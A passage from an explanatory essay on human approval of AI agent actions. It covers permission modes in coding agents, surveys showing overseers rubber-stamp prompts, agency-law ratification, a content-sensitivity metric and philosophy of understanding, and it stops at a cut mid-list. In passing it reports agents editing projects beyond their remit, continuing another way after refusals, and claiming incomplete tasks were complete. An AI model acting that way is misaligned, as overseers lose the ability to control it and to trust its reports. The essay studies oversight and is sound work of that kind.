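# What Human Approval of AI Actions Must Rest On: Understanding, Trust or Checkable Claims

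## What it means to ask a person to approve an AI's action

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on things outside itself, such as by editing files, running commands, sending messages, spending money or changing a machine's settings. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Because these actions can do damage, developers commonly add an approval step, where the agent stops, shows a person what it proposes to do and waits for a yes or no. The person who decides is the overseer. Approval is the overseer's act of saying yes, whatever their reasons.

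People usually want an approval to make an action permissible and to make it the overseer's own decision. An approval that does both is an authorization. But agents increasingly ask for approval of actions the overseer cannot fully follow. An engineer can say yes to a command she does not understand, and the command will still run. Something more must be true for her yes to count as an authorization. Patients, company directors and mathematicians reading a proof too long to check have long faced versions of the question of what that is.

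To build an agent, developers give a language model a list of tools, with a description of each. The model reads the user's request and writes a structured instruction to use one of the tools. An ordinary program around the model carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such systems, treats the use of a tool as the moment when permission matters, because that is when a plan starts to affect the world.

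Several parties can be involved in a single tool call: the person who made the request, the organisation that configured the agent, the main agent that divided the task, the sub-agents that took on parts of it, and the service that performs the operation. Conventional software gives a logged-in user permission for a particular operation. With an agent, one party may want the result, another may choose the operation, and a third may hold the password.

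### Kinds of approval step

Coding agents, which write and run software, have the most developed approval steps, and nearly all the evidence about approval in daily use comes from them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers the main kinds of approval. In its Manual mode, according to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The overseer sees and decides on one action at a time.

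In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the project's code until the user approves the plan. The user can then approve each edit separately or let the agent proceed, which means approving edits it has not written yet.

A user who grants a standing permission allows a class of actions in advance, such as any edit inside the project folder or any command that matches a rule. They never see the individual actions, so they judge only the limits on what the agent may do. By comparison, someone who approves a single command sees the exact action but often little of its purpose, and someone who approves a plan sees the purpose but not much of the detail.

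Most products mix these. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox that limits what it can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in its usual setting works freely inside the project folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientific computing, with three levels. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. At "approve", the level in between, it edits the user's own project files freely but needs approval for every computing job it submits. The platform also makes agents ask before they write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an unnoticed change to an agent's own configuration could alter what it needs permission for.

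### Why the overseer often cannot follow

Time is the plainest reason. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates agents by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human expert. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length had reached about a working week in METR's November update and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An overseer who reviews the result of such a task for half an hour spends about an eightieth of the time a person would have needed to do it, and many overseers spend less. A practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) said "I'm not going to read anything" when describing having three hours to deliver something.

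Professionals can also lack the expertise they need, even in their own field. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write that their users also approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired or both.

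An agent may also take hundreds of steps before it asks a person anything, and base its request partly on work it handed to sub-agents. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that you can't really perceive what the sub-agents are doing. Agents display some of their reasoning as they work, but 42.1% of the survey respondents in the same study sometimes skip it or read only part of it, because they lack time or there is too much of it.

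Approving an action is also harder than it looks. Wu and colleagues point out that a code reviewer inspects something that exists and can return to it, whereas someone approving an action must predict the effects of something that has not happened yet and may leave no trace in the code. Developers who review code carefully do not seem to take more care when approving actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within what chance could produce. The overseer also cannot simply rely on the agent's own account, since 41% of respondents often see agents report a task as complete when parts of it are missing or broken.

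### Approval in practice in late 2026

The most detailed study of how people answer these requests is by Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter look at the command or the title. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. Because the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, all these answers probably overstate how careful people are.

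People mostly pay attention to how far an action can reach. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% are more willing when the limits of the access are clear. More than half would never grant full administrator rights, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Experience with a tool, or its vendor's reputation, sways 57.0%. These are sensible things for a busy person to consider, but most of them concern how bad the action could be, not whether the agent is right to propose it. The closest most respondents come to judging that is asking whether the request fits the task.

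How well the practitioners say they understand their agents depends on how they are asked. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understand what their agent does. In the interviews, where people had half an hour or more to talk, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The two samples differ, so the exact gap is not very informative, but the interviews are probably the better guide. In the same survey, 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim to be doing.

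Two incidents from the interviews bear on what an approval covers. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects as well. The permission allowed all of those edits, but the practitioner had not intended them. Another practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

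The evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But Wu and colleagues found that the 65 developers in their sample who work on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The survey results do not explain this difference. Wu and colleagues decline to call approval without close review a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk action may need only a brief look.

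Researchers and regulators have largely given up on the idea that a person could approve each action when an agent takes a long series of them. Many instead favour requiring human decisions only at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive or hard to undo an action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, asks organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has specified.

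Companies that sell coding agents have begun to let other AI systems approve the agents' actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code still asked before every file write and command by default when the company introduced "auto mode" in March 2026. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. OpenAI's Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, but offers a reviewer agent as an option.

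Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases, which left 3 for a person.

How well such reviewers judge is unsettled. Trębacz and colleagues report that theirs caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overreached. However, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's request. The test cases differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic warns users not to treat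 auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. The human overseer will probably get fewer but harder questions, because the routine requests disappear first.

### The water company

An invented case, away from software, shows what such a harder question might look like. An operations manager at a water company works with an agent that plans how the company treats and moves its water. The agent proposes a new schedule for dosing (which chemicals go into the water, and how much) and for pumping. It derived the schedule from a simulation that the manager cannot read. She has 30 minutes to say yes or no, and the agent tells her four things:

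- Running costs will fall by 8%.
- Lead at the tap will stay under the legal limit.
- The company can restore the old schedule within two hours.
- The chance of low pressure in one hillside district on a hot day will rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50.

Lead matters because water dissolves it from old pipes, and the dosing affects how much dissolves. The promise about the old schedule covers the settings of pumps and dosing equipment, but not the recovery of water already in the mains. On the hillside, if each summer has twenty hot days, the district could expect one day of low pressure in ten summers under the old schedule and four under the new one.

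The manager understands every sentence of this, but she cannot see how the simulation led to it. She is also deciding whether to approve a whole plan, so a single yes would cover every pump start and dose in the schedule, none of which she will look at separately.

### Three things a yes could rest on

Her approval could rest on understanding why the new schedule has the effects the agent describes. She would understand this well enough to say how the recommendation would change if, for example, the summer were cooler or a pump were out of service.

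Approval could rest on calibrated trust, which is confidence in an agent that matches how often the agent is right on the kind of case at hand. The manager could have this trust without knowing how the simulation works. She would need good evidence of how reliable the agent is on schedules like this one, since a good record on an easier task would not settle that.

Approval could instead rest on checkable claims, which the manager, or a checker independent of the agent, can test without repeating the agent's work. She would leave most of the simulation unchecked and pick out the decisive claims, those that would change her yes to a no if they were false. If one of them is about returning to the old schedule, an engineer could switch a single pumping station to the new schedule and back, and time it.

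## Authorization, ratification and the rubber stamp

Courts have long had to decide when a person's approval makes someone else's act count as their own. The rules they use, known as agency law, cover brokers, attorneys, company officers and anyone else who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The standard summary of the US rules is the third Restatement of Agency, whose core sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so its rules do not govern AI agents directly, but they distinguish kinds of approval that are easy to confuse when the request comes from a program.

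### Authority before the act, ratification after it

Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal wants the act done. The definition does not require the principal to understand the act. For example, a car owner who tells a broker to sell at a fair price has authorized a sale to a buyer she has never heard of.

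Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the effect it would have had if the agent had been authorized all along. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, Judge Ikuta (2018), writing for a US federal appeals court, set out the rule from sections 4.01 and 4.06 that ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts, unless the principal was aware of that gap and ratified anyway. In the Restatement's illustration, a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and ratifies the agent's purchase without inspecting it has accepted the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

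The same exception applies to a principal who knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further. In the case before Ikuta, a marketing company had hired a firm that sent unlawful text messages. The company knew the firm might advertise by text, but its contract required the firm to obey the law. Ikuta held that ordinary marketing was not a warning sign, so the company had not ratified the messages. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes a contrasting ruling, *Henderson*, which held that a jury could find that the defendant, USA Funds, had ratified debt collectors' calls by staying silent and continuing to take the benefits while knowing facts that called for investigation. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has stricter wording. It requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant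 events".

Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, points out in *Ratification* that authority given in advance can cover everything the agent does for the principal and "need not be particularized deal-by-deal". Ratification, by contrast, must concern identified conduct and rest on all the material facts. In one case DeMott describes, an attorney settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that taking this payment ratified the settlement. The court would not find ratification without looking further into the facts, because nothing the client had signed mentioned adopting the settlement.

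So a person may hand over all her affairs knowing almost nothing about what will follow, but she must know everything that matters about a finished deal before she adopts it. This looks backwards, because handing over all her affairs exposes her to far more.

Other rules in the Restatement suggest why the law works this way. When a principal gives general authority, the deals it will cover do not exist yet, so nobody can state their terms. The principal is protected instead by limits on the agent, who must stay within the authority given and loses it once circumstances show that the principal would no longer agree. Ratification applies where the agent has already exceeded those limits, and it removes most of the principal's remedies. DeMott explains that in US law the principal usually gives up any claim against the agent, and becomes liable for misrepresentations the agent used to get the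 deal. The principal's own knowledge is then almost the only protection left.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Section 8.06 covers an agent who wants permission for something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as dealing with the principal on behalf of an opposing party. A principal can give this permission beforehand, but the agent must still disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal has indicated that they already know these facts or do not wish to know them. The permission must also concern a specific act or a specified type of act. These rules seem to require more knowledge for an approval that sets aside a limit protecting the person who gives it.

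### What this implies for prompts and standing rules

An approval prompt comes before the action, as authorization does, but after the agent has chosen the exact command, so there are definite facts for the overseer to know. When the agent works in a sandbox, it asks because the action falls outside what the overseer has already allowed. Approving such a request sets aside a limit, so it is closer to ratification than to a general grant of authority. The approval should rest on the facts that would change the overseer's answer.

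Many prompts do not supply those facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found 31 in which an uninformative prompt played a part. In one, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". Approving that routine-looking command permits whatever code the script contains.

An overseer who clicks through such a prompt usually knows that she has not checked what she is approving, so the exception for knowing ignorance would bind her to her approval if the rule applied. The exception determines who bears the risk but does not make her approval informed.

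The closest parallel to ratification is a request that arrives when the work is half done. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new system and then asks to move the rest. Refusing would leave the records split between two systems, so the overseer may approve only to avoid that. DeMott notes that under US agency law, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss does not thereby release the agent.

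Standing permission requires the overseer to know less, but in law it works only because the agent is expected to use judgment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the Restatement requires an agent to infer, "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". A rule in a settings file that allows every command beginning with "python" only matches text. The practitioner whose agent changed other projects in the workspace had permitted those edits, but in the legal sense he had probably not authorized them, because a sensible agent would have known that he wanted only one project changed. Legal authority also ends when the agent should realize that the principal would no longer agree, whereas a rule stays in the file until someone deletes it.

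Very broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. 5% allow any command outright, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice also allows any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off altogether.

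Asking people to write more thoughtful rules may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) compared rules that users wrote in advance with per-action approval and automated review. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the user-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the agent had to prompt them for a decision, and they approved most of the overreaching actions at those prompts.

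In agency law, a principal who knowingly let similar acts pass has given the agent some reason to think the next one is welcome. Salerno and colleagues argue against reading repeated approvals of AI agents this way, because users may approve out of tiredness or to meet a deadline. They also want users to be able to specify how far a refusal extends, since refusing to let an agent open a password file is different from ruling out any approach that needs the password.

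### The rubber stamp

Approval can satisfy the legal test for actual authority even if the person gave no attention to what they were approving. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on how people and AI agents hand work to each other, calls this kind of approval a rubber stamp and defines it as "approval invariant to content, which would have said yes regardless".

The definition concerns what the approver would have done with a different proposal, so the speed of an approval is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. Lumbroso notes that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the approver has read the reasons. A committee can also discuss a proposal for three hours and still be certain to pass it. A record of the decision often does not settle the matter either, because a choice recorded without its grounds may have had none or may have had undisclosed ones. Lumbroso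 therefore proposes that records state what would have reversed the choice.

The "content" of a proposal can mean what it says or what it will do. The water company's manager would have refused if the agent had told her that lead at the tap would exceed the legal limit, so her approval is not a rubber stamp with respect to the message. But if the simulation were wrong about lead and the message still gave the reassuring figure, she would approve however carefully she read it, so her approval is a rubber stamp with respect to what will come out of the taps.

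### Measuring content-sensitivity

No one can rerun a single decision with a different proposal, but it is possible to see how often people say yes to proposals that differ. Content-sensitivity is the approval rate for harmless proposals minus the approval rate for harmful ones:

content-sensitivity = P(yes, given a harmless proposal) − P(yes, given a harmful proposal)

An overseer who approves 95 of 100 harmless proposals and 20 of 100 harmful ones scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1. A rubber stamp scores 0, and so does someone who refuses everything or tosses a coin, because their answers don't depend on whether a proposal is harmful. Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's index and use it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

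The subtraction matters because an approval rate means little on its own. If 97% of an agent's requests are fine, an ideal overseer approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. Telling the two apart requires looking at how they answer harmful requests.

An overseer can score well on a test by responding to what a command contains, but not to the reason it is dangerous. Suppose he refuses every command that contains the word "delete", and all the harmful commands in the test happen to contain it. He will score well, but he will then approve a harmful command that uses another word and block a harmless command to delete temporary files.

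The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although a needless refusal may waste a minute while a bad approval may destroy a database. And the score depends on how well the test disguises the harm, since people who catch an obviously harmful command may miss a subtle one.

A low score also doesn't prove that someone is rubber-stamping, because people can respond closely to things other than harm. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt their agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A measure based on harm would miss much of what these developers pay attention to.

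### What Anthropic found

The best available numbers come from Anthropic's August post. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

To test how people respond to a harmful request, the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented to them as a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among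 those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

If 13.6% refused, 86.4% approved. Subtracting that from the 97% gives a content-sensitivity of 0.97 − 0.864, or about 0.11. This estimate is rough because the 97% comes from customers working on their own projects, while the 86.4% comes from hired testers working on somebody else's. Anthropic gives no approval rate for the testers' harmless prompts, so we can't do the subtraction within one group.

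Still, the testers' content-sensitivity on this kind of command was at most 1 − 0.864 = 0.136, however they treated harmless prompts, because no approval rate can exceed 100%. After 50 prompts it was at most about 0.05. Even these ceilings are very low for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures cannot show how attention was spread. One tester in seven may have read everything and the rest nothing, or everyone may have read now and then.

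This also makes it harder to interpret the fall from 17% to 5%, which compares different testers rather than the same testers over time. Fatigue is a natural explanation and fits what practitioners say about themselves, but the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster than the others from the start.

The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably guess that a study environment was safe to break. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% said they are more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated may instead have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to explain why an automated reviewer should replace these prompts by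 default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He wants more outside confirmation of how well the product resists attacks, but readily accepts that people stop paying attention to constant requests.

Some evidence from real work points the same way. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those run with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, even though these users had something to lose. But the sample included only flagged sessions, and the figure doesn't show how many such actions users refused, so it cannot replace the testers' 86.4% in the subtraction. The level of content-sensitivity in daily work remains unknown, though it would be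 surprising if it were high.

### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. This may be because people can judge plans but not commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent products, lends this explanation some support. It found that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information of any approval request, while the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect the exact changes to a file are less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This is only an association, and careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect changes and to scrutinize sensitive actions.

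Much of the gap could have more ordinary causes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option for turning down a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Rejecting a plan is therefore often a request for another draft, while declining a command is closer to a plain refusal. A rate of 39% means roughly two rejected drafts for every three approved ones, which could happen even if nearly every task ended in an approved plan.

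Plans may also need to be rejected more often than commands. A misunderstanding of the task tends to show up in the plan, and developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave misunderstanding as their most common reason for stepping in. The user may have corrected it before the agent runs individual commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, a perfect overseer would produce these same figures.

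The two groups of users probably also differ. People who ask for a plan first have chosen to slow down, perhaps because the task is large. They get one plan to approve instead of possibly dozens of prompts, and approving it commits them to more than approving a single prompt would.

Plans probably get different responses partly because they are easier to understand, but the published rates cannot show how much this matters. The rates do make it unlikely that plan approvals are mostly rubber stamps, because a user who tells the agent what to change has generally read at least some of the plan. That user might still miss a dangerous step, and Anthropic's testers were given a dangerous command but not a dangerous plan. To measure how much approval depends on a plan's content, researchers would have to add a harmful step to otherwise sensible plans and count how many people still approve them.

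## Understanding, knowledge and what an approver must grasp

People may judge plans better than commands because they understand plans better. But "understanding" a plan can mean following the words or seeing why it should work, and an overseer might do the first without the second. Philosophers who study knowledge have argued about this kind of difference since the late 1990s, often using the example of a burned house.

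*Testifying Understanding* (Boyd, 2017) quotes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father who knows this tells his young son. The boy already knew that the house had burned down, and now that he has heard the correct cause from someone who knows it, he also knows why. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down.

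The water company's manager could be in the boy's position. Suppose the agent adds that lead will stay under the legal limit because the new schedule increases the phosphate dose. If she takes the agent's word for this and doesn't know what phosphate does inside a lead pipe, she can name the cause but doesn't understand how it works.

### What understanding adds

Alison Hills, another philosopher, argues that understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reproduces her list. Applied to the fire, someone who understands why the house burned down can, in the right circumstances:

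1. follow another person's explanation of the fire;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude from the state of the wiring that the house burned down, or probably did;
4. draw the matching conclusion about a similar case, such as a workshop with damaged cables;
5. give the right explanation when told only that the house burned down;
6. give the right explanation of a similar event.

The boy can do some of this from memory, such as answering "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned down. He probably couldn't do the same for the workshop, because nobody has told him the answer. Hills applies the same account to moral questions. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that, for these questions, the account neglects first-personal experience.

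In *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, Stephen Grimm (2005) argues that people ask why something happened because they sense that it could have gone otherwise. On his account, to understand why it happened is to grasp what the difference between those possibilities depends on. Someone who grasps this can anticipate how a change in one thing would change another, and so can say what would have happened if things had been different.

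A person can accept an explanation without understanding what it explains. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines that all the gauges in his Volkswagen go dead and his mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. He has excellent reason to believe the mechanic, but he cannot see how a switch could have that effect. More explanation may not help. Grimm points out that a student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word and still not see how the theorem depends on those steps. Similarly, an overseer could question an agent at length, agree with forty statements about a simulation, and still be unable to say what would happen if a pump failed.

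### Degrees of understanding

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm disagrees with Pritchard about the boy, who in this version hears the cause of the fire from a fire chief. If the boy sees that the fire would not have happened with sound wiring, Grimm credits him with some understanding, though less than the fire chief has.

Grimm makes the same point about chopping onions. He understands why his eyes water because he knows that the onions cause it, not the time of day or the color of his shirt. A chemist who knows which sulfur compounds are responsible understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. But the chemist may not know the underlying physics, so if Grimm's grasp did not count as understanding at all, it would be hard to say why the chemist's should.

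A person can also understand a whole subject, at least, while holding some false beliefs about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes Catherine Elgin's example of a second grader who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has grasped something about evolution. An overseer who works from a simplified picture of a water network may understand it well enough, as long as the simplification does not hide anything her decision depends on.

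### Whether an explanation can pass it on

If understanding is an ability, telling someone things may not be enough to give it to them. Linda Zagzebski thinks a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions in which a student comes to understand. Hills also denies that testimony, the philosophical term for learning from another person's word, can give people understanding in the way it gives them knowledge.

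Boyd replies that this depends on how hard the matter is for the listener. Anyone who has seen a simple video game can understand how to play Pong from being told that you move the paddle to hit the square. They still have to grasp how the pieces fit together, but they do that just by making sense of the sentence. Expertise makes more things this easy. An experienced boxer may understand how to fight a left-handed opponent from being told that it's like fighting a right-handed one, except that you counter the left, while a beginner would have to work at it.

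On Boyd's account, the manager can learn a good deal from the agent because she knows her own network. Suppose the agent tells her that the savings come from pumping at night, when electricity is cheap, and that the tank above the hillside runs low on hot evenings as a result. She can see that the risk would be smaller in a cool summer, and that much of the saving would disappear if night electricity stopped being cheap. She would probably learn less from a single sentence about the lead, because understanding it takes chemistry she has never studied. So she understands the schedule's effect on water pressure well but knows little about its effect on lead, which is the part that concerns people's health.

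Boyd's argument assumes that the speaker understands the subject and that the listener regards the speaker as trustworthy. But an agent might give a tidy explanation that has little to do with why its schedule works. Philosophers disagree about what a listener gains from such a source, as part of a larger disagreement about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

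Grimm thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge. Zagzebski thinks the two differ, because a person can know something without knowing that they know it, but can't understand something without understanding that they do.

Grimm responds with the example of a refrigerator that stops working because of a short circuit. Someone then unplugs it for fear of fire. You notice the unplugged cord and think you understand why the refrigerator stopped. Your explanation is wrong, but you feel exactly as you would if you did understand.

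Jonathan Kvanvig objects that a reader can come to understand something by luck. A reader might happen to pick up an accurate book about the Comanches when most of the other books within reach are full of errors. Many philosophers would deny that he knows what the book reports, since he could so easily have picked up an inaccurate one. Kvanvig says he can still understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. To do so, he has to have the facts right and see how they fit together.

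Grimm replies that this example could involve either of two kinds of luck. If the author invented everything and happened to be right, the reader gains neither knowledge nor understanding. If the author was careful and the reader was lucky to find the book, there is a good case for crediting the reader with both. Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne: six children each look up the capital of Austria in a different book, and only one of the books is correct. When Hawthorne asks people which child knows the capital, they pick the one who read that it is Vienna.

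Pritchard takes a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he agrees with Grimm that a source that is right only by accident cannot give understanding. But he thinks that someone who relies on a good source surrounded by bad ones can understand without knowing, which would mean that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Studies of how people judge such cases offer mixed support for this view.

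A more recent dispute concerns abilities. Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge already requires abilities like those on Hills's list, so understanding needs nothing special. Morita objects that she has confused the abilities people use to gain knowledge with those they acquire when they understand. His example is a student who is good at judging which chemistry textbooks to trust. She learns from one that the shape of the ammonia molecule makes it polar, meaning that its electric charge is unevenly spread. She knows this, but she may be unable to work out from the shape of a water molecule whether water is polar too. Similarly, an overseer could be excellent at judging which agents to believe but have no idea what their plans would do in a heatwave.

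The dispute matters in practice when the agent supplies the explanation. If Grimm or Pritchard is right, the manager understands the hillside risk only if her source is right, and not just by luck. To the extent that she relies on the agent, an approval that seems to rest on her understanding also rests on trust. She can rely on the agent less by comparing its explanation with what she knows about the tank herself. On Kvanvig's view, she could understand the risk even if the agent were unreliable and happened to be right, but when she had to decide, she could not tell a lucky correct explanation from a plausible mistake.

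### Whether people can tell that they understand

People are often wrong about whether they understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. People also take back claims to understand, like a student who thought she understood a subject until she saw her grade.

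Grimm notes that astrologers and conspiracy theorists also seem to "see" how things are connected. He thinks this happens because the ability to grasp connections works only as well as the beliefs a person brings to it. This is a particular problem for experienced overseers. The manager's knowledge of her network lets her take in the agent's explanation quickly, but if she is wrong about how the hillside tank fills, a false explanation may seem obviously right to her.

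So an overseer's statement that she understands is weak evidence that she does, as the gap between the software practitioners' survey and interview answers suggested. Asking her for a prediction is a better test. Before running the simulation for a cool summer, the manager could write down what she expects to happen to the hillside pressure, then compare her prediction with the result. If she is right several times, she probably understands how the simulation behaves, but she would still need other evidence that the simulation matches the pipes.

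### The argument that authorization requires understanding

An approver might have no need for any of this. The case for thinking that she does is short:

1. To authorize an action is to make it one's own decision.
2. A decision answers to reasons.
3. Nobody can answer to reasons they do not grasp.
4. So nobody can authorize an action without grasping the reasons for it.

The first premise follows from what authorization is, but it leaves open how much the decision includes. The car owner who told her broker to sell at a fair price decided to sell, but left him to choose the buyer. The manager decides whether the company should replace the old schedule with the new one. She does not decide that a particular pump should start at ten past two in the morning, although it will start then because of her decision. She needs reasons only for changing schedules, and these are far fewer than the steps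 in the simulation.

Nobody else can make the manager's decision for her, but she may base it on what others tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a parallel point about belief. Nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, yet people learn from each other's testimony all the time.

The second premise could mean that people can ask the decider to justify the decision, or that the decision would have been different if the reasons had been different. The manager does reasonably well on both readings. If a resident on the hillside asks why the taps ran weak in July, she can say that the company accepted a higher risk of low pressure in return for an 8% saving, which is a reason even if the resident thinks it a bad one. And if the agent had put the risk at 1 in 5, she would have refused. Someone who rubber-stamps decisions fails on the second reading, because they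 would have approved anyway. Some choices, such as which of two identical tins to take from a shelf, seem to be made for no reason, but they hardly need oversight.

I doubt the third premise can stand as written.

 

Grimm's example of the dead gauges illustrates the problem. He does not understand how a bad switch could cause the fault, but he can still tell the mechanic to replace it, and the repair is then surely his decision. He can give a good reason for paying for a new switch, and he would not have paid if the mechanic had found nothing wrong with the old one. He understands how the switch's condition bears on whether to replace it, and he can make this decision without understanding how the switch affects the gauges.

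So the premise is plausible if grasping a reason means seeing how it bears on the decision, but false if it means understanding why the reason is true. The manager sees how lead bears on her decision, since she would refuse any schedule that put lead levels over the limit. On the plausible reading, she can accept the claim about lead on someone else's word if she has good grounds to believe it.

If the manager takes it on someone's word, though, she will not know when it stops being true. Suppose the water entering the works becomes more acidic in August. Someone who understood the chemistry would know to check the lead again, but the manager would not. This hardly matters for a single purchase, but it matters a lot for a schedule that will run all summer, unless somebody else is watching or the agent has stated its reversal condition, the circumstance in which it would have recommended something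 else. Approvals that are meant to last longer therefore require someone to understand more.

### Four things an approver could understand

The argument concludes that an approver must grasp "the reasons", but an overseer who sets out to understand a proposal could be trying to understand any of these:

- the act, meaning what the agent will actually do;
- its likely effects, and those of the alternatives;
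- the agent's reasoning, meaning how it arrived at the proposal;
- the agent's general strengths and limits.

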